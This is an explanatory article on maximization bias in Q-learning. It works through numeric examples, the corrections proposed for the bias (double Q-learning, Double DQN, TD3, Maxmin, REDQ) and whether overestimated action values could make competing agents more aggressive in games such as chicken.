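# Maximization bias and overestimated action values in reinforcement learning agents

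## How agents learn action values, and the games used here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents estimate what each action is worth and usually take the one with the highest estimate. Because the estimates come from limited and noisy experience, the highest one tends to be too high, an error called maximization bias.

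Overestimating action values might matter a good deal when agents compete. Suppose two agents want the same resource, and each can attack or give way. Each has attacked a handful of times, mostly when the other happened to give way, so each now greatly overestimates the value of attacking. Both attack, and both end up worse off than if they had both given way. Theorists of war call the human version mutual optimism. Each side expects to gain so much by fighting that no settlement can satisfy both. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* traces this argument to the historian Geoffrey Blainey. In the paper's simple bargaining model, war breaks out only when both sides are optimistic, although their optimism comes from missing information and need not be a mistake.

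Strong evidence shows that learning agents overestimate action values. It is much less certain whether the overestimates make agents more aggressive, and whether pessimistic estimates would make them less aggressive, because few experiments have tested the link directly.

### Action values and the Q-learning update

At each step an agent observes the situation it is in (the state), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It aims for a high total reward over time, not just a high next reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 3 per step has a discounted total of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30.

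The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of this discounted total if it takes the action there and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989, builds these estimates from experience. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action, and after each step it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

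Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. a′ runs over the actions available in s′, and "max" takes the highest of their current values. The target is r + γ × max_a′ Q(s′, a′), and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves toward it. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write the same rule as a weighted average, (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the target, which shows that a small α preserves more of the agent's past experience.

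Suppose two agents play the same contest repeatedly, and the state is what both did in the last round. One agent's value for attacking is 10. It attacks, the other gives way, and it receives a reward of 4. In the new state, its values are 12 for attacking and 11 for giving way. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 0.1, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, so the value for attacking in the old state rises to 10 + 0.1 × (14.8 − 10) = 10.48. If the other agent had also attacked, the reward had been −5, and the values in the new state had been the same, the target would have been 5.8 and the updated value 9.58.

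Now suppose the estimate of 12 was too high by chance, and both actions in the new state are really worth 11. The update still uses 12, so the target is 0.9 too high, and the update adds an excess 0.09 to the value of attacking in the earlier state. Later updates can carry this error further back. Updating one estimate toward a target that contains other estimates is called bootstrapping, which is why an error in one state usually spreads to others.

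An agent that always took the action with the highest value might never discover that it had misjudged another. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the environment's rules stay fixed, the values in the table converge to the true ones with probability 1. Under these conditions, overestimation in a table is a problem only before the values converge. In practice, learning may stop before then, and the rules don't stay fixed for an agent when a second agent is learning in the same environment.

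Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means the agent learns the value of always taking the best action even though it sometimes explores. With an on-policy method, the agent learns the value of the behavior it follows, including the exploration. Sarsa, the best-known on-policy relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random.

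In a standard example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls when it makes a random move. Sarsa settles on a longer path further from the cliff and collects more reward during training. The Q-learning values are correct for an agent that never moves at random, but the agent in training sometimes does. An action's value can therefore differ from the reward it brings even without maximization bias.

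Tables become unworkable when there are many states. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state, often as an image, and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its outputs toward the same kind of target as before. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs, one for each move in a small grid world, and lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 during training. Because the same weights serve every state, correcting the values for one state also shifts the values for others, which adds a source of error that tables do not have. Some agents do not choose by comparing action values and are instead trained with policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to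 better than expected reward.

### Learning alongside other agents

The simplest way to put several learners into one environment is to have each agent learn from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treat the other agents' actions as part of the environment. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) calls this independent learning. In independent Q-learning, every agent runs the update above on its own table. This approach is crude, but its results are often comparable to those of far more complex methods.

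When one agent changes its behavior, the rewards that follow from another agent's actions change too, so action values that were once accurate may become wrong. Albrecht and colleagues summarize a 2010 analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes, which makes the idealized assumption that learning steps are infinitely small. Under this assumption, independent Q-learners always reach a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by switching alone) in some two-action games, while in others they do so only under certain conditions or never. In the prisoner's dilemma, their strategies can vary chaotically, and they can average more reward than they would by playing the equilibrium.

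In self-play, by contrast, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. This matters for mutual overestimation because two independent learners form their errors from separate experience, so one may overvalue attacking while the other does not. When both sides of a game use the same table or network, they share any overestimate.

### Three games

Much of the theory uses games with two agents and two actions each. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the two rewards add up to zero, so no outcome can be bad for both agents. The three games below are general-sum games, in which both agents can lose. They are symmetric, so the table gives only one agent's payoffs.

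| Game and action | Payoff if the other cooperates, yields or hunts stag | Payoff if the other defects, attacks or hunts hare | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Chicken: yield | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken: attack | 4 | −5 | 9 |
| Stag hunt: stag | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stag hunt: hare | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent a higher reward whatever the other agent does, but two agents that defect get 1 each, while two that cooperate get 3 each. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. In this game, attacking earns a high reward if the other agent yields and a very low one if the other agent also attacks.

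The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's, which Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, retells: hunters can bring down a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can run off after a passing hare. Long calls hare the risk-dominant strategy, since its payoff does not depend on the other hunters, and stag the payoff-dominant one. (Game theorists usually define risk dominance more strictly, and by that definition the payoffs here leave the two tied, because stag pays better exactly when the other agent hunts stag more than half the time.)

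Leibo and colleagues sort such games by the motive for defecting. Greed is a motive when exploiting a cooperator yields more reward than cooperating with one, and fear is a motive when cooperating with a defector yields less than mutual defection. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear. In their version of chicken, two attackers get 0 each, while here they get −5 each, so a clash is an outright loss.

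### Risky actions and aggressive actions

From here on, a risky action is one whose payoff varies widely. An aggressive action seeks gain at another agent's expense and harms both agents if both take it. The two are easy to confuse because attacking is often a gamble. They coincide in chicken, where the payoff from attacking varies by 9 points with the other agent's choice and the payoff from yielding by only 2. In the stag hunt, however, cooperating is the riskier choice. The payoff from stag varies by 4 points, while hare, the uncooperative choice, always gives 2. In the prisoner's dilemma the spreads are 4 and 3, so the actions barely differ in riskiness.

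Whether a learning error that inflated the values of risky actions would push agents toward conflict depends on the game. In the stag hunt, if the other agent hunts stag 40 percent of the time, hunting stag is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 per round and hunting hare is worth 2, so an agent with accurate values hunts hare. An agent that overestimates the value of stag by 0.5 hunts stag instead, and if both agents make this error, each gets 4 rather than 2. In chicken, if the other agent attacks 20 percent of the time, attacking is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2 and yielding is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The gap is again 0.4, so overestimating the value of attacking by 0.5 makes an agent attack, and if both agents make this error, each loses 5.

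### Three questions to keep apart

An estimate can be too high without changing the agent's choice, and the error can change the choice without causing conflict. Discussions of overestimation and conflict tend to conflate the error, the changed choice, and the conflict.

Whether an estimate is too high depends on what the other agent is doing. In chicken, attacking is worth 3.1 if the opponent attacks in one round out of ten, but 2.2 if the opponent attacks in two. An agent that still estimates 3.1 after the opponent makes this change overestimates by 0.9, solely because the opponent changed. Anyone who reports overestimation among competing learners therefore has to specify which opponent behavior the "true" value assumes.

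An error changes the agent's choice only if it reorders the actions. In the chicken example, the agent still yields if it overestimates both attacking and yielding by 5 points, or if it overestimates only attacking, by 0.3 points. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, overestimating defection can't change the choice, because defecting already pays more. Overestimating cooperation could, but the error would have to exceed 1 point at the very least.

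Conflict depends on the second agent. If an agent wrongly switches to constant attacking against an opponent that attacks 20 percent of the time, the two collide in one round out of five. In the other four, the agent gets 4 and the opponent gets 1. The opponent is learning too, and against a constant attacker it gets 1 for yielding and −5 for attacking, so it will probably learn to yield. The payoffs are then unequal, but the agents no longer collide. Attacking is now worth 4, so the agent's earlier overestimate has become an underestimate.

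In a game this small, even when both agents overestimate the value of attacking, the error corrects itself almost at once. If we ignore future rewards and set α to 0.1, one clash lowers an agent's value for attacking from 2.7 to 2.7 + 0.1 × (−5 − 2.7) = 1.93, well below its value of 2.6 for yielding. Mutual overestimation can cause lasting conflict only if something sustains the error, perhaps a very low learning rate or an environment with so many states that the agents keep meeting situations in which they have not yet clashed.

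Agents can also learn aggression when their value estimates are accurate. In Gathering, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, two independent deep Q-network agents collect apples for 1 point each and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while after two hits. Hitting the rival earns no points. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often in environments where apples were scarce and removal lasted long, and less often where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. Agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, when the agent can collect apples without competition. The researchers tracked how often the agents fired and what they earned, but not how accurate their action values were. Where apples were scarce, removing the rival may have made firing as valuable as the networks estimated. Showing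 that overestimation contributed would require comparing the networks' values for firing with the rewards that followed, then checking whether agents with corrected values fired less.

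## Why the largest of several noisy estimates is too high

Suppose an agent has two actions, both truly worth 0, and its estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and −1 only when both are −1, so its average is +0.5. An agent that takes the higher estimate as the value of its best action will therefore overestimate that value by 0.5 on average.

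To put this generally, let q(a) be the true value of action a, Q̂(a) the agent's estimate, and E the average over all the experience the agent might have had. Assume that every estimate is unbiased, so that E[Q̂(a)] = q(a). The maximization bias is then

bias = E[ max_a Q̂(a) ] − max_a q(a)

The bias of the highest estimate can't be negative. Whatever experience the agent has had, the highest estimate is at least as high as Q̂(b) for any action b. Since Q̂(b) averages q(b), the highest estimate averages at least q(b). This holds for every action, including the best one, so E[max_a Q̂(a)] is at least max_a q(a). This is a case of Jensen's inequality, from which *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (Zhu and Rigotti, 2021) derives the bias. The bias is zero only if a truly best action always has the highest estimate.

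The Q-learning target contains the maximum of several noisy estimates. Van Hasselt (2010) pointed out in *Double Q-learning* that Q-learning uses the highest estimate in place of the highest expected value. His remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value.

### How the size depends on noise and the number of actions

Suppose a state has four actions, each with a true value of 0 and rewards with a standard deviation of 1. After four tries of each action, the average reward for each has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the four estimates is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.51. An agent that uses the highest estimate as the state's value therefore overestimates it by that amount on average. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation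 of the errors, so halving it takes four times as much data, or sixteen tries of each action.

The bias also grows with the number of actions, but each added action raises it by less. In the table, all actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Number of actions | Bias, normal errors | Bias, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
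| 2 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.85 |

The formula behind the last column comes from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that first described the problem in Q-learning. They assumed that all m actions in the next state have the same true value, and that a function approximator such as a neural network adds an independent error to each, uniform between −e and e. The highest of m uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Stretching that range to run from −e to e gives 2e × m/(m + 1) − e, which simplifies to e × (m − 1)/(m + 1). After discounting, the Q-learning target is too high by

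γ × e × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

If the true values differ, the bias lies between zero and this upper limit. With two actions and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.5, the bias is 0.28 when the actions are equally good, 0.10 when one is better by 0.5, and 0.03 when one is better by 1. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a small one in board games, where few moves are good. In the chicken game above, attacking and yielding have the same value when the opponent attacks one round in seven. The bias is largest near that point, where a small error is also most likely to change the agent's choice.

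The overestimation also depends on how independent the errors are. If the same error affects every action in a state, the maximum is off by exactly that error, which averages zero. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that the errors of real function approximators usually depend on one another, and that the effect on overestimation is hard to quantify.

### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

Let b be the amount by which the maximum in a typical state is too high. An update passes γb to the state before. The maximum there adds its own b to values that are already γb too high, so the state before that receives γ(b + γb) = γb + γ²b. Over a long chain of states the total approaches

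γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ)

With b = 0.51 and γ = 0.9, the overestimate is 0.46 one step back, 0.87 two steps back and 1.24 three steps back, and it levels off near 4.6. With γ = 0.99, it levels off near 50. These are worst-case figures because they apply only when every state along the way has several equally good actions and new estimation errors. A state where one action is clearly better than the others adds almost nothing to the overestimate.

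Thrun and Schwartz used this sum to predict when Q-learning would fail. In their setting, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, so true values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, and the agent reaches it by moving toward higher values. If γb/(1 − γ) exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above 1/(1 + b), the estimates instead rise with distance from the goal. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, b is 0.2 and the limit on γ is 0.83.

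They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle by choosing among five possible moves. With the most successful of six approximators, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With a less successful one, a neural network with linear outputs, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although the reward at the goal was only 1. The robot's errors were neither uniform nor independent, so the experiment suggests the problem doesn't depend on the exact assumptions of the proof.

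### A losing branch with many noisy actions

A textbook example shows how the bias can lead an agent to the wrong choice. Every episode starts in state A, where the agent goes left or right. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to state B, which offers many actions. Each ends the episode and gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average.

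Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once. With a learning rate of 0.1 and starting values of 0, each estimate is a tenth of the one reward that action produced. The highest of the ten averages about 0.14. There is no discounting here, so the estimated value of going left moves toward 0.14, while the value of going right stays at 0. The agent therefore goes left, and in B it mostly repeats the action that happened to give a high reward. Further rewards pull that action's estimate down, but then another action has the highest estimate. The agent has to try many of them repeatedly before its estimate for going left falls to the true value.

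In simulations of this example, the agent explored 10 percent of the time, so exploration alone would send it left in 5 percent of episodes. On average over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first went left far more often than right. Even in the long run, it went left about 5 percentage points more often than it would have from exploration alone.

*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant in which going left leads to one of eight noisy states with only two actions each, and the learning rate shrinks from about 0.1 to 0.03 over 200 episodes. Q-learning again preferred left early in training, so the effect doesn't require a state with many actions.

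### When the bias changes what an agent does

The agent in this example errs because it overestimates the value of left more than the value of right. Only left leads to a state with a noisy maximum, and the difference in bias exceeds the true gap of 0.1 between the two values. If both actions led to equally noisy states, the agent would usually still rank them correctly.

An uneven bias can also help. If the mean reward in B were +0.1, the same overestimate would draw the agent toward the better branch sooner. In a master's thesis on Q-learning, Pentaliotis (2020) also concluded that overestimation can hurt or help, depending on the problem.

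An action's own reward enters its value estimate directly, and only the value of the next state is computed with a maximum. When agents compete, attacking therefore has a larger maximization bias than yielding only if it leads to states whose best action is harder to identify. Highly variable payoffs from attacking are not enough by themselves. In a repeated game with a single state, both actions lead back to that state, so the maximum adds about the same excess to both estimates.

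When estimates are noisy, the action with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly by luck, so on average it will turn out worse than its estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and the highest bidder in an auction tends to overpay for a similar reason. Trying the action again soon corrects an estimate that started too high. But an agent that gives up on an action after an unlucky start may never correct its estimate, which then stays too low. This opposite error is called the hot stove effect.

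### Why the bias fades in some agents and persists in others

When action values are stored in a table, the bias disappears once the values converge. For convergence, Zhu and Rigotti require finitely many states and actions, and rewards with finite variance. The learning rates for each state-action pair must also sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth update satisfies both conditions. The infinite sum lets the agent correct any initial error, and the finite sum of squares ensures that the noise eventually averages out.

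A constant learning rate violates the condition that the squared learning rates have a finite sum. With a rate of 0.1 and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23, however long training lasts. This is why the agent in the textbook example still goes left too often after hundreds of episodes. A rate of 0.01 reduces the fluctuation to about 0.07, but the agent then learns ten times more slowly. A rate that shrinks to zero is also unattractive against an opponent that keeps changing, because the agent would eventually stop adapting.

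Neural networks add errors that more data may not remove. A network of fixed size usually can't match every action value exactly, so some error remains even without noise in the rewards, and taking the maximum favors actions whose errors are positive. Thrun and Schwartz contrasted such networks with methods that store every example, where the errors can shrink toward zero as examples accumulate.

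Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, suggests that overestimates also last longer than underestimates. The paper splits the errors in a Q-learning table into a positive and a negative part and bounds how slowly each can shrink. The maximum tends to skip actions whose estimates are too low, so those errors have little effect on earlier states, but it tends to select actions whose estimates are too high, which spreads the errors. The bound for negative errors therefore only has to cover one optimal policy, while the bound for positive errors has to cover every possible policy. The guaranteed rate of decline for positive errors is never faster than for negative errors, and in some problems it is slower.

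Lee's example has a single state and two actions that always pay 0, so both have a true value of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent updates action 1 in 90 percent of steps and action 2 in the other 10 percent. Action 1 starts at −20 and action 2 at +1. Both updates use action 2's value as the maximum because it is higher. Action 1 therefore moves toward 0.9 times the value of action 2, and its own large error doesn't affect the target. Action 2 moves toward 0.9 times its own inflated value, so each update removes only a tenth of the error it would remove if the target were correct. With a learning rate of 0.05 and updates that follow their average, the error of −20 halves within 15 steps and reaches zero after about 70, while the error of +1 takes nearly 1,400 steps to halve.

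Lee cautions that the theorem compares upper bounds, so positive errors need not shrink more slowly than negative ones in every run. Nor does the theorem prove that Q-learning overestimates on average. The errors in the two-action example come from the starting table, not from noisy rewards, so the example shows how long overestimates can last but not how they arise. Positive errors also lasted longer in ten simulated runs of the left-or-right problem, which does have noisy rewards. With a constant learning rate, the bounds guarantee that both kinds of error eventually become small, but not that they vanish.

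### What experiments show about learning rates and other factors

Chen, Schomaker and Wiering (2021) tested the effect of the learning rate in *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*. They trained neural networks with Q-learning to cross an empty maze of 100 cells, where the best action at the start was worth −3.28. After 5,000 episodes, networks with a learning rate of 0.005 estimated this value at −1.71 on average, those with a rate of 0.001 at −2.63, and those with a rate of 0.0001 at −3.19. When the rate fell from 0.001 to 0.000001 during training, the average estimate was −3.28. Because every move in the maze had a fixed result, the overestimates must have come from the networks' own errors.

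An overestimate can have little effect on performance. In the same experiment, networks trained with a learning rate of 0.001 overestimated the starting value by 0.65, yet all ten runs earned the highest possible reward in the last episode. However, rewards had become unstable late in training.

Learning rates can also be too low. In CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the true starting value was 20, but networks with a learning rate of 0.00001 estimated it at 8. These networks had barely learned to balance the pole, so they had not overcome the bias. A falling learning rate worked much better, though its estimate of 20.7 was still slightly too high.

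Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, also varied the discount factor and the noise in the rewards. One of their tests used a table and a grid of nine cells, where each step paid either −12 or +10 at random and the goal paid 5. The best action at the start was worth 0.36, and standard Q-learning overestimated it by 14.43. Each of three changes removed most of the error:

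- A constant learning rate of 0.05 reduced the overestimate to about 0.1.
- A discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.95 reduced it to 1.25.
- Using a running average of past rewards in the update, instead of the latest reward, turned it into an underestimate of 1.42.

The standard version in this test used a learning rate that fell over time, which had worked well in the mazes. The difference is probably due to the initial learning rate. Schedules for tabular methods often start near 1, so the first random rewards almost completely overwrite the estimates, while the maze schedule started at 0.001.

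The discount factor had an even larger effect in CartPole. With γ = 0.999, a deep Q-network overestimated a starting value of about 181 by 1,459. With γ = 0.97, the true value was about 34, the overestimate was 3.5, and the agent balanced the pole just as well. According to the formula γb/(1 − γ), this change would shrink the bias about 31-fold if b stayed the same. The bias actually shrank about 420-fold, so the errors in individual states must have shrunk too, or something besides the maximum must have inflated the values. Lowering γ can change which action is best, so it is not a general remedy.

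In blackjack, where the agent only chooses whether to draw another card, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found an overestimate of just 0.008. They call their results preliminary, and they tuned the settings on the same tasks they reported, so the improvements may not carry over to other tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* that overestimation also grows with the number of agents.

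### Other errors that resemble maximization bias

Maximization bias arises from noise in the estimates, even when that noise averages to zero. If 100 agents independently estimate the value of one action whose true value is 0, their estimates will average close to 0. If each agent instead reports the highest of its four estimates from the earlier example, the average will be close to 0.51, and adding more agents will not bring it down.

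Maximization bias is different from overconfidence in stated probabilities. A forecaster is overconfident if the events it rates as 95 percent likely happen less often than that. Suppose an agent playing chicken predicts that its opponent will yield 95 percent of the time, when the true figure is 80 percent. It will value attacking at 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 5 = 3.55 instead of 2.2, even though it hasn't taken a maximum. The values in a Q-learning table can be far too high even though the table contains no probabilities.

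A wrong reward function can produce aggression even when every estimate is exact. If a designer sets the reward for a clash to −1 instead of −5, attacking an opponent that yields 80 percent of the time is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3, against 2.6 for yielding. Attacking is then the correct choice under the rewards the agent receives, and more data, a lower learning rate or a second set of estimates would only make it attack more reliably.

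## Double estimators, minimums and ensembles

Maximization bias arises because Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best action in the next state and to value it. Most corrections either separate these two steps or combine several estimates into one that is lower or less noisy.

### Choosing with one table and valuing with another

In van Hasselt's double Q-learning, the agent keeps two tables, A and B, and picks one at random to update after each step. If it picks A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in A for the next state, but takes the value of a* from B:

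Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

If it picks B, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so a lucky reward that raises an action's value in A doesn't raise it in B. The agent can still use both tables to choose actions, for example by averaging them.

In the earlier example of four actions worth 0, pooling all four tries of each action made the highest estimate 0.51 too high on average. If tables A and B each get two of the four tries instead, their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71. The highest value in A averages 0.73, but B's value for the same action averages 0, which is correct. However, B's value is noisier than the highest pooled estimate, which has a standard deviation of 0.35.

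The double estimator can't be too high on average, because B's estimate of a* averages the true value of a*, which can't exceed the value of the best action. The average error is zero if A always picks a best action, as it must when all actions are equally good, and negative otherwise. Suppose one of the four actions has a true value of 0.5 and the others 0. Table A then picks the best action only 46 percent of the time, so B's estimate averages 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23, which is 0.27 too low. The highest pooled estimate would be 0.21 too high on average, so the double estimator has the larger error here.

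Van Hasselt tested double Q-learning on a simulated roulette table with 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, and an option to walk away with $0. After 100,000 rounds in which every action received an update, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n still valued the bets at more than $22 each. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced this to about $9.60. Double Q-learning converged much faster, without significant underestimation.

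In the nine-cell grid with random rewards of −12 and +10, double Q-learning also earned much more than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate, so an agent can choose better actions without having much better value estimates. Zhu and Rigotti point out that when rewards vary little, double Q-learning converges more slowly than Q-learning because it alternates between two tables.

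### Double Q-learning with neural networks

A deep Q-network already has a second set of weights, called the target network. This is a copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of steps, which keeps the targets stable. In the original method, the copy both chooses and values the next action. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proposed Double DQN, in which the main network chooses the action and the copy values it:

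target = r + γ × Q_copy(s′, a*), where a* has the highest Q_main(s′, a)

They trained both versions on Atari games and compared the estimated values with the rewards the final agents actually collected. The original network's estimates were consistently too high, and far too high in some games, even though the games are deterministic and their rewards therefore contain no noise. In the two most extreme cases, scores dropped when the overestimates began. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate, and its training was more stable.

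The separation is only partial because the copy is an older version of the same network and shares many of its errors. Right after each copying step, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as the original DQN target.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, restored more of the original design by training two value estimators, each with its own target copy. One estimator's copy chooses the next action and the other's copy estimates its value. The two estimators train on separately drawn batches of experience. In the main version, they share all hidden layers and differ only in the output layer. This version updates both estimators every eight steps, while Double DQN updates its single estimator every four.

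Across 57 Atari games with five runs each, the new method outperformed Double DQN in 47 games and overestimated less in 42. Its average score over the middle half of results was 31 percent higher. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The new method's lower update rate doesn't explain the difference. On a subset of 11 games, it still overestimated less with its update rate doubled, and halving Double DQN's rate didn't improve Double DQN's scores.

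More separation lowered the estimates further but did not improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the values were often too low, and the typical score was 23 percent above Double DQN's instead of 31 percent. Giving each of these networks its own store of experience lowered the values again and substantially hurt performance. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that shared layers and other stabilizing choices help the networks learn, so some of the gain may have little to do with bias.

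### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Robots and other systems with continuous actions often use an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, outputs an action, and another, the critic, estimates its value. Training pushes the actor toward actions with high estimates, including those whose estimates are too high, even though no step compares all the actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) that this causes overestimation under some basic assumptions. Double DQN's remedy barely helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and copied networks remain too similar.

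Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values for the next action a′:

target = r + γ × min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Clipped double Q-learning computes the target from the smaller of two critics' values. The actor trains against the first critic, so that critic's value for the chosen action is likely to be too high. Taking the minimum ensures that the target is never higher than it would be with the first critic alone. TD3, which uses this method, outperformed existing methods on every simulated control task in the study, but it also delays the actor's updates and smooths the targets, so the minimum doesn't account for all of the improvement.

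*Maxmin Q-learning*, by Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), extends the minimum to any number of Q-tables. For each action, the agent takes the lowest value among N Q-tables, then uses the highest of these minimums in the target. The table below compares the methods on the four-action example, with normally distributed errors. The methods with two Q-tables give each one two of the four tries.

| Method | Average error, all actions worth 0 | Average error, one action worth 0.5 |
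|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled estimate | +0.51 | +0.21 |
| Double estimator | 0 | −0.27 |
| Clipped double estimator | −0.09 | −0.38 |
| Maxmin with two tables | +0.19 | −0.12 |

No method has the smallest error in both columns, and the agent doesn't know in advance which column describes its situation.

Increasing N makes it more likely that at least one table has a low value for a given action, so the minimum falls. Lan and colleagues calculated the bias for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −e and e:

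bias = γ × e × (1 − 2t), where t = m/(m + 1/N) × (m − 1)/(m − 1 + 1/N) × … × 1/(1 + 1/N)

With N = 1, this reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's formula for ordinary Q-learning. As N grows, t approaches 1 and the bias approaches −γe, the lowest possible error. With four actions, no discounting, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every table, the bias is 0.52 for one table, 0.16 for two, −0.06 for three and −0.48 for eight. With 100 actions, eight tables are needed to make the bias negative.

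If the tables share a fixed amount of experience, each gets less data and becomes noisier as N grows. According to Lan and colleagues, the minimum of an action's N estimates has lower variance than a single table's estimate from all the data only when N is at least 8. In the four-action example, that many tables would cause severe underestimation.

### Averages and random subsets

Averaging reduces noise without deliberately lowering the values. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) averages the estimates of several earlier versions of the network. If four sets of estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the bias in the four-action example would fall from 0.51 to 0.26. In practice, successive versions of a network share errors, so the bias falls by less. Averaging finitely many estimates can't remove the bias entirely, because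 the maximum still tends to pick actions whose remaining errors are positive.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains an ensemble of N critics but takes the minimum over only M of them, chosen at random for each update. They proved that, for a given level of error in the critics, the expected bias depends on M and not on N. Raising M moves the bias from positive to negative, while raising N reduces the variance of the ensemble's average. In Maxmin Q-learning, a single number controls both bias and variance. Yang and colleagues use ensembles to correct overestimation in systems with several agents.

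REDQ usually has ten critics and takes the minimum over two of them. It also makes 20 updates for every step in the environment, which helps it learn from little experience but would normally make overestimation worse. On four simulated robot tasks, it learned much faster than a standard actor-critic method that made the same number of updates per step.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the bias varied across states and actions. REDQ's values were slightly too low almost everywhere, while the standard method's errors were uneven and fluctuated during training. Uneven errors matter more because they can change which action ranks first. Large ensembles require a lot of computation, however, so *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes smaller ones.

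### When underestimation does harm

Fujimoto and colleagues argued that underestimation is far better than overestimation, because values that are too low tend not to spread to earlier states. But an agent that avoids an undervalued action may not discover that the action is good.

Lan and colleagues tested this with two versions of the left-or-right problem that differ only in the average reward of the left branch's eight noisy actions. When the average was −0.1, every method learned to go right, and double Q-learning learned fastest. When it was +0.1, Q-learning was the fastest to learn to go left, while double Q-learning settled on the wrong behavior. Maxmin Q-learning with two to eight tables moved toward the correct behavior in both versions.

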